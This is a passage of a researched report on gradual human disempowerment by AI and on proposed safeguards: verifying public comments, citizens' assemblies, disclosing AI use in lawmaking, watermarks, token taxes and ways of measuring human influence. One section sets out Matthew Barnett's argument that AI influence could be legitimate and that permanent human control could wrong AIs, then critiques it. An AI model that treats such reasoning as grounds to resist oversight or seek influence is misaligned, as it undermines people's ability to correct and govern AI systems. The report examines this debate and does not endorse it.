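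Slow adoption gives people time to choose a different direction. Unger and Narayanan (2026) argue in *Steering AI Beyond Automation* that developers could design AI to make teams of people more capable instead of trying to replace them. But they say that economic incentives and the culture of computer science favour automation, so this alternative would take deliberate effort.

The disagreement about speed is mainly about forecasts, which can be checked each year against figures on working hours, jobs and AI research. A slow pace is more reassuring if institutions can adapt faster than the technology changes society. They don't always do so. For example, Congress took about as long to replace its weakened lobbying law as electricity took to transform factories.

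### Could it be right for AI to have influence?

Matthew Barnett, who argues that AIs would have reasons to respect people's property, also questions whether people should try to stay in charge. Barnett distinguishes violent disempowerment, in which AIs kill people or take their wealth, from peaceful disempowerment, in which people keep their rights and may live well but have a smaller share of wealth and status and make a smaller share of decisions. Barnett compares the peaceful kind to the Industrial Revolution, when landowning aristocrats lost their dominance as a class but many became richer by investing in the new industries.

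Barnett also compares AI with immigration and generational change. When many people move to a country, the earlier residents become a smaller share of its workers and eventually of its voters, but they may also become richer. Every generation leaves its country to people with somewhat different values. Someone who died in 1850 might be horrified by today's marriage laws, but few people think the dead should have kept control over those laws.

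These comparisons suggest that losing influence can be harmless. Barnett goes further and argues that AI's influence could be legitimate. A child can grow up, gain the freedoms of an adult and use them to become powerful. Barnett sees no moral reason to deny the same freedoms to an AI with similar mental abilities just because it is made of different material.

To test this view, Barnett asks readers to imagine parents who have their children genetically engineered to serve them. If a child developed other wishes, even a harmless one to collect paperclips, the parents would have the child's mind rewritten. Most people would be appalled, but Barnett thinks many researchers talk about aligning AI in much the same way. Barnett expects advanced AIs to have complex preferences and perhaps conscious experiences, and leans towards thinking that any being with meaningful preferences matters morally.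 Barnett still accepts that people should extend freedoms to AIs cautiously, because they have much less experience with AIs than with children.

One reply is that children are much more like the people they replace than AI models are. Children inherit the same basic needs and emotions, and they usually grow up among people who love them. AI models learn from human writing, so they have something in common with people, but companies also train them to be useful products. Small differences between generations could add up quickly. If each generation kept 95 percent of the previous one's values, only 36 percent would remain after 20 generations. That would take people about 500 years, but AI models only 20 if a new one replaced the last every year. Human values probably don't drift this steadily, because every child is born with much the same needs, and it isn't clear that anything similar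 would keep an AI's values stable.

Another objection is that no electorate has voted on whether AIs should gain a growing share of influence. Voters in a democracy can influence how many immigrants their country admits, and an immigrant can't make a thousand copies of himself overnight. Barnett could answer that nobody asks older people for permission before a child is born. But every generation has to leave its influence to someone, whereas people could decide not to make AIs independent.

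A change can also stay peaceful and still end in harm that nobody chose. Barnett's definition of peaceful disempowerment excludes cases in which AIs impoverish people or subvert the law until people have no rights. The definition is clear, but it doesn't explain what would keep the process peaceful once people had little influence left. The aristocrats owned land and money that the new industrialists could use, and they often married into industrial families. People might have less to offer AIs, especially if human work were worth almost nothing.

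AIs might not even gain influence the way the new industrialists did. Industrialists and workers gained wealth partly from their own work. But companies could copy AI workers cheaply, so competition would probably push an AI's pay down to the cost of running it, while people would start out owning nearly everything. Some AIs might still become independent in other ways. For example, if the filter company's owner died, its agents might keep running it based on their best guess of what she would have wanted.

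The dispute depends partly on whether a change that begins peacefully would stay peaceful, which is a forecast, and on whether AIs have experiences, which is a question of fact that researchers have no agreed way to test. Even if both questions were fully answered, people could still disagree about whether humans have a special claim to shape their own society. Many people also believe that animals' suffering matters without believing that animals should help make the law, and someone could take the same view of AIs.

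If Barnett is right, keeping AIs permanently under human control could wrong them, which would be a real drawback of some safeguards. But the argument only supports giving influence to AIs that have wishes of their own. As long as the filter company's agents simply pursue their owner's profits, their million comments give her more influence over the lead rule than the parents have, and Barnett's moral argument does not justify this.

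## Which safeguards have been tried or proposed, and do they work?

Building AI agents to obey the law would stop the filter company from using residents' names without permission. Other safeguards would have to address the company's lawful comments, articles and lawsuits, and researchers have tested only a few of these safeguards. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment as a whole. Most existing proposals protect one part of public life, such as public comments, the drafting of laws or the income of musicians.

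### Checking that comments come from people

The main federal advice on suspicious comments is *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021). It comes from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which recommends better procedures to other federal agencies. ACUS advised agencies to group identical comments with software and to flag comments they know a computer wrote. It also recommended that people who find their names on comments they never sent be able to have those comments removed or made anonymous.

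This advice is older than ChatGPT, and parts of it are outdated. Grouping software works well on copies but less well on 200,000 letters that a language model has each worded differently. ACUS also suggested tests such as reCAPTCHA to tell people from programs. In 2024, Andreas Plesner, Tobias Vontobel and Roger Wattenhofer of ETH Zurich built a program that solved every picture puzzle in a common version of reCAPTCHA.

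Even a perfect test of this kind would show only that a person was present, not that they were the resident named in the letter. An agency could email each named sender and count only the letters they confirm. But when staff in Southern California contacted 172 supposed senders about the gas heater rules, only two confirmed their messages. At that rate, about 230 of the 20,000 emails would have counted. Some of the people who didn't reply had probably agreed to their letters, so this rule would have excluded those letters along with the forged ones.

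In 2024, Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed "personhood credentials", which would let people prove to a website that they are real and have not already commented, without revealing who they are. A company could then no longer pose as 10,000 residents, though it could still pay that many to submit comments prepared for them. People without the right documents or a smartphone might be unable to comment at all.

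KALW's *New bill would allow local governments to disregard AI-generated submissions* (2026) reports that California state senator Christopher Cabaldon told a hearing that AI-generated requests and comments were already overwhelming small local governments. His bill, SB 1159, passed its final votes 74 to 0 in the Assembly and 37 to 0 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) shows that the bill became law on 30 September 2026. Most California laws take effect on the following 1 January.

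The central idea of California's bill SB 1159 is to exclude AI systems, autonomous agents and robots from terms such as "person" and "member of the public" in the state's open government laws (California Senate Privacy Committee, 2026). An agency that gets a records request from an AI agent acting alone would not have to treat it as a citizen's request.

A California Legislature analysis lists the gas heater emails as a reason for the bill, and a former head of the state's air regulator expressed hope in the Fort Worth Star-Telegram that it would tighten the law on using people's names. But the new definition is poorly suited to that problem. The emails carried the names of real residents, so each one appeared to come from a person, and officials would still have to ask the residents whether they had agreed. Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, objected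 that the bill created barriers to participation without doing much about fraud, according to a California Assembly analysis.

The same analysis proposed amendments to protect people's freedom to use AI when they contact the government. The parents would need this protection if a chatbot helped them with their comment. It would also help the filter company, because its owner is a person and could send whatever her agents wrote.

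Federal action has been slower. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Technology and Public Commenting* (2024) describes a bill to carry out much of ACUS's advice, but Congress did not enact it before its term ended. In April 2026, ACUS began looking for consultants to study how agencies process comments, including with AI. According to Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026), ACUS limits their fees to $25,000 and expects them to take part in a full meeting of the conference in December 2027 or June 2028. Marcum and Paine mention that ACUS also asked the public for information on the subject in October. Agencies that already sort comments with AI may therefore not get official advice on how to do it until 2028.

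### Weighing arguments and asking citizens at random

An agency that ignores the number of comments has much less need to know who sent them. In 2021, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) took no position on how much the number of comments should matter. Randolph May, one of its senior fellows, added a statement warning against treating comments as a vote on a proposed rule.

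Some advocates disagree, including a writer for the Center for Progressive Reform who argues that agencies should take mass expressions of opinion more seriously. In 2021, Free Press' *Pro-Democracy Groups and Leaders Urge Federal Agencies Not to Silence Public* warned that controls on fake comments could discredit real ones, and said open participation mattered especially to communities of colour. These objections were stronger when sending a letter took some effort. Planning Magazine reports that Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, like Kreps and Kriner, expects AI to make all comments less credible.

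Officials can also learn what the public wants from a citizens' assembly, in which organisers choose people by lottery, pay their expenses, let them question experts and ask them for recommendations. A company can't flood an assembly with supporters, because it doesn't control who gets in. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended changing the constitution's ban on abortion, and 66 percent of voters in a 2018 referendum supported repealing it.

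France's climate assembly shows how citizens' assemblies can disappoint. Its 150 members made 149 proposals in 2020, at a cost of about €5.4 million. President Macron had promised to pass their proposals on "without filter", but the government weakened or dropped many of them. The members later rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

At that price, an agency couldn't hold an assembly for each of its rules. A weekend meeting of twenty residents would cost far less, and they could still tell the regulator whether they would pay a little more for tested filters. But they would need reliable briefings. If the organisers used AI to summarise the comments, the company's 40 objections could still shape the discussion.

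### Who is responsible for the text of a law?

Disclosure is the mildest safeguard for drafting. Public Citizen points out that US federal agencies already have to publish inventories of how they use AI. An inventory might show that a department uses a chatbot for rulemaking, but it doesn't have to identify which rules or passages the chatbot wrote. Public Citizen (2026) thinks the federal government shouldn't use AI in rulemaking at all, but because agencies already do, it also recommends ways to reduce the harm.

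Several legislators have voluntarily disclosed their use of AI. NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026) mentions Alexander Kolodin of Arizona, who used ChatGPT for part of a 2024 bill on political deepfakes. But disclosure can draw criticism. In October 2026, opposition politicians attacked South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, for citing Google's Gemini in support of a decision about who should attend cabinet meetings. If only officials who disclose their use of AI are criticized, others will learn to keep quiet about theirs, so disclosure probably has to be compulsory.

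A disclosure note would also have to be specific, because "AI assisted with this bill" is uninformative once nearly every office uses AI. It should identify who supplied the first draft, whether a member's staff, a chatbot or a lobbyist, and which definitions changed afterwards. Readers could then see, for example, that nobody had discussed filter jugs.

A stronger rule would make a named official answer for the text. Some experimental evidence supports this. In a follow-up to their simulated flying task, Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that people made fewer automation errors when they expected to answer for their overall performance or accuracy. Courts have long had a similar rule, which makes lawyers responsible for the filings they sign. But lawyers have submitted invented citations in hundreds of cases since ChatGPT appeared, despite fines and public embarrassment.

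The named official also needs enough time and authority to change the draft. An official without them can only take the blame, and the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A legislative committee could test whether named drafters understand their work by questioning them without letting them use a chatbot. That would take perhaps an hour per bill, which is practical for bills that reach a vote but not for all the drafts that the House's lawyers prepare.

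One proposal would amend California's constitution to stop AI from replacing human decisions in lawmaking. Assembly member Maggy Krell announced the plan in December 2026. NPR reports that a law would be invalid if AI had replaced human decision-making in its creation. Legislators could still use AI for research, analysis and help with drafting. Two-thirds of both houses would have to approve the amendment before it went to voters.

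Krell did not explain how anyone would determine that AI had made the decision. The law professor Ryan Calo told NPR that such a measure would have to specify very precisely what it forbids and to whom it applies. Without a clear test, the amendment could strengthen the groups it is meant to restrain. If a legislator's assistant had once asked ChatGPT about a lead law, the filter company could sue to strike down the whole law, and even a weak suit might delay it. Legal experts also told NPR that lobbyists and other outside groups often write bills that legislators adopt with few changes. Krell's proposal would not apply to a bill written by a human lobbyist.

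### Labels, hidden marks and human-only categories

For media, the broadest law is the European Union's AI Act. It requires companies that make AI generators to mark the output so that software can recognise it. People who publish deepfakes must disclose them, and publishers must also disclose some AI text on matters of public interest. These duties started on 2 August 2026, but an amendment gave makers of generators already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. The rules are too new for there to be evidence of their effects.

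A 2026 California bill would shift the state's disclosure rules from visible labels to hidden marks embedded in AI content, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation End of Session Check In*.

Content Credentials are signed records attached to a file that show its origin and edits. They are useful only if platforms keep them and show them to people. In October 2025, the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in a description that people had to open.

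A watermark is harder to remove than an attached label because it is part of the content itself. Google's SynthID slightly changes which words a model chooses, in a pattern that software can detect later. In a test with about 20 million Gemini responses, users rated marked and unmarked text about equally good. But someone can weaken the pattern by having another model reword the text, and a developer of an open model can't force users to leave the watermark switched on.

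Whether labels change what people do depends on what they are deciding.

| Study | What the label changed |
|---|---|
| Altay and Gilardi (2024), nearly 5,000 people in the US and Britain | People believed labelled headlines less and were less willing to share them, even if the headlines were true or a person had written them |
| Gallegos and colleagues (2025), 1,601 Americans | Labelled policy messages were just as persuasive, although nearly everyone believed the labels |
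| Luo and colleagues (2019), more than 6,200 customers of a Chinese finance company | Sales fell by about 80 percent when a chatbot disclosed at the start of a call that it was a machine |

A label matters on a headline because readers have little to judge except its source. People can find the reasons in a policy message convincing no matter who wrote it, so a label on the filter company's articles would probably do little to weaken their arguments against yearly lead tests. Of the three studies, only the sales study measured purchases, but customers in 2019 were less used to talking to machines than people are now.

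Labels can also make unlabeled content more believable. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that when some false headlines carried warnings, people were more inclined to believe false headlines without one. If platforms label AI content only when its makers disclose it, a dishonest publisher's unlabeled AI article might look more trustworthy than it would if nothing were labeled.

Some organisations reserve awards, certification or chart places for people's work. The Grammy Awards require human authorship, and the Authors Guild certifies books as "Human Authored" on the author's word. In January 2026, the organisation behind Sweden's official music chart excluded a largely AI-made song that had topped Spotify's Swedish chart, though fans could still play it. Such measures can protect prizes, publicity and some income, but they don't necessarily change what people listen to. Deezer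 excludes AI tracks from its recommendations, which probably does more for human musicians' share of attention.

### Taxing AI and limiting its political spending

Unlike labels and disclosure, taxes could change companies' and governments' reasons to replace people. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), the position paper that compared AI economies with oil states, proposes a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. At a rate of 10 percent, an AI company would owe the government 10 cents for every $1 worth of tokens a customer used.

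The paper uses a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood to show why governments may need such a tax. The largest share of GDP that a government could raise by taxing work is:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly taxable income from work shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5 and capital gets 40 percent of income, the limit is about 46 percent of GDP. If capital's share rises to 90 percent, the limit falls to 9.5 percent, and no tax rate on wages could raise more.

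Irwin and colleagues prefer a token tax to other taxes on automation partly because the country where people use the AI would collect it, even if the servers were elsewhere. Cloud companies would check the bills. They would first try to verify the token count from outside the model, then use a standard rate based on average use, and inspect the model's internal workings only if both methods failed. No country has tried this system. The tax would be hard to apply to people who run models on their own computers, a problem that Irwin and colleagues leave to future research.

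A token tax could raise money, but it would do little to reduce AI's political influence. It would cover only final consumption, so a chatbot that one business sold to another would be exempt. For the same reason, the filter company would probably pay nothing on the tokens its agents used for lobbying. Even if it did, a 10 percent tax would add at most 20 cents to the price of a $2 letter.

A tax on AI would not automatically keep governments dependent on citizens. Consumers would pay it indirectly, which preserves some of the dependence, but they could hardly withhold it in protest, as taxpayers have sometimes done. Todd Moss, a development economist at the Center for Global Development, proposed that oil states give oil income directly to citizens and then tax part of it back, so that the government would have to justify taking it. The same approach might work for an AI tax. Each adult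 might get $5,000 a year, for example, and parliament would have to ask voters' permission to tax it.

There is some evidence that people hold a government to account more when they think of its budget as their taxes. In a study published in 2013, Laura Paler ran a campaign with more than 1,800 people in an Indonesian district. Some learned about the district's budget in terms of taxes they paid, others in terms of windfall income. The tax group was more willing to monitor the government and act against an incumbent. The experiment didn't test whether a government that didn't need its citizens' work would give in to such pressure.

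Lawmakers could also restrict political spending by companies that AI runs. In *Bluman v. FEC* (2011), a federal court upheld the US ban on election spending by foreign citizens because a country may keep people outside its political community from influencing how it governs itself. The same reasoning could justify a ban on election spending by an AI that owned its own property.

It works less well for the filter company, whose American owner belongs to that community. After *Citizens United*, a court might see a ban on her company's spending as a limit on her own speech. She could also hire one human manager and argue that AI no longer runs the company. Rules that apply to every company would avoid the need to define which ones AI runs. Campaigners in Montana, for example, have proposed that the state, which gives companies their legal powers, stop giving them the power to spend money on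 elections. This would also stop companies run by people from spending on elections, so it would restrict more speech than a rule about AI alone.

### Safeguards that depend on the state

Many of these measures use one institution to protect another. The state might tax AI companies to support people without jobs, or subsidise human musicians and reporters. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this shifts the burden instead of removing it. People now have partly separate sources of influence in the economy, culture and the state, but they would come to rely on the state's good conduct for all three.

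State support can protect newspapers and families but also make them easier for the government to punish. Suppose AI companies attract most of the advertising that used to pay for the parents' local newspaper, and a state grant lets the paper keep its reporter. If the reporter writes that the government weakened the lead rule as a favour to the filter industry, the minister who approves the grant has a reason to cut it. Parents who live on public payments may also hesitate to protest for fear of losing them.

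This has happened without AI. Hungary's government under Viktor Orbán directed state advertising to friendly media while critical outlets struggled. But the Nordic countries have subsidised newspapers for decades and still have some of the freest media in the world, partly because their rules leave politicians little freedom to reward or punish a particular paper. They also had strong democracies before they introduced the subsidies, as Norway did before it found oil.

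Public funding therefore seems safer when individuals decide where the money goes. Since 2017, Seattle has given residents four $25 vouchers that they can donate to candidates in city elections. Alan Griffith and Thomas Noonen estimated that the programme increased the number of donors by about 350 percent. A city could offer similar vouchers for local news or live music. A hostile government could still abolish the programme, but taking vouchers from every voter at once would be more visible than refusing one newspaper a grant.

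Governments could write the rules for public payments, press grants and elections into constitutions while they still need their citizens, which would make the rules harder for later governments to change. But a constitution, like an election result, has little force unless judges, officials and soldiers act on it, and AI might eventually do their jobs.

### How could anyone measure people's influence?

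Nobody can tell whether these safeguards work without measurements. For the economy, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggest tracking the human and AI shares of popular content and how much people depend on conversations with AI. For the state, they suggest tracking AI's role in legal work and policymaking, the complexity of laws, and how well democratic procedures still change results.

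Few of these figures exist yet. National accounts don't separate AI from other capital, and companies rarely report who made a decision. Researchers could compile a smaller set from records they already have, and the US Congress and music streaming in France would be practical places to begin.

| | US Congress | Music streaming in France |
|---|---|---|
| Production | The share of new bills that appear to contain AI-written text | The share of Deezer's new tracks that AI made |
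| Attention | The time between the release of a bill's final text and the vote | The share of genuine plays, and of songs in the national chart, that are AI-made |
| Outcomes | How closely votes follow opinion in members' districts | The share of listeners who choose to hide AI music |

The texts of bills are public, so researchers could run an AI detector on them. Repetitive legal language might confuse the detector, but testing it on bills from before 2022 would show how often it mistakes human writing for AI. The time between a bill's final text and the vote also matters, because members need time to read a bill before they can weigh it. In France, Deezer already publishes figures on AI music uploads and their overall share of plays, so it would only need to report French listeners separately. Its planned switch for hiding AI music would show how many listeners object strongly enough to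 use it.

The most useful figure would be the one that links votes in Congress to public opinion. The Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey, asks tens of thousands of Americans how they would vote on some of the same bills as their representatives. Researchers could compare the districts where most people support a bill with those where most oppose it:

R = (share of members voting yes where most people support the bill) − (share voting yes where most oppose it)

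If 75 percent of members from supportive districts vote yes and 40 percent of members from opposed districts do, R is the difference, 35 points. It would be zero if members voted the same way whatever their voters thought. R roughly estimates how much the vote would have changed if people had wanted something else, although districts also differ in other ways, especially in party. A fall in R over ten years would be a warning, but it wouldn't prove that AI was the cause. Researchers would have to check whether R fell faster in offices that used AI more.

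None of these figures would have revealed the missing filter jugs. The survey covers a handful of prominent bills, whereas narrow interests usually benefit from details that no pollster asks about. To check such details, a legislature could pick 50 provisions at random each year and have independent lawyers trace who first suggested each one and whether any member had discussed it. The lawyers could do this at modest cost if members agreed to share their emails and earlier drafts.

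Measurement could also suffer from the shifted burden if only the government held the data, because outsiders need to be able to repeat the calculations. They can already do this for federal rulemaking, where Marcum and Paine used two free copies of the records on regulations.gov to study 62,432 sets of documents and 19.77 million comments. Outsiders also exposed the faulty comment counter, which Marcum and Haddad later found the government had repaired. But 129 agencies don't take part in regulations.gov, and some, including the Federal Communications Commission, keep comments in their own systems.
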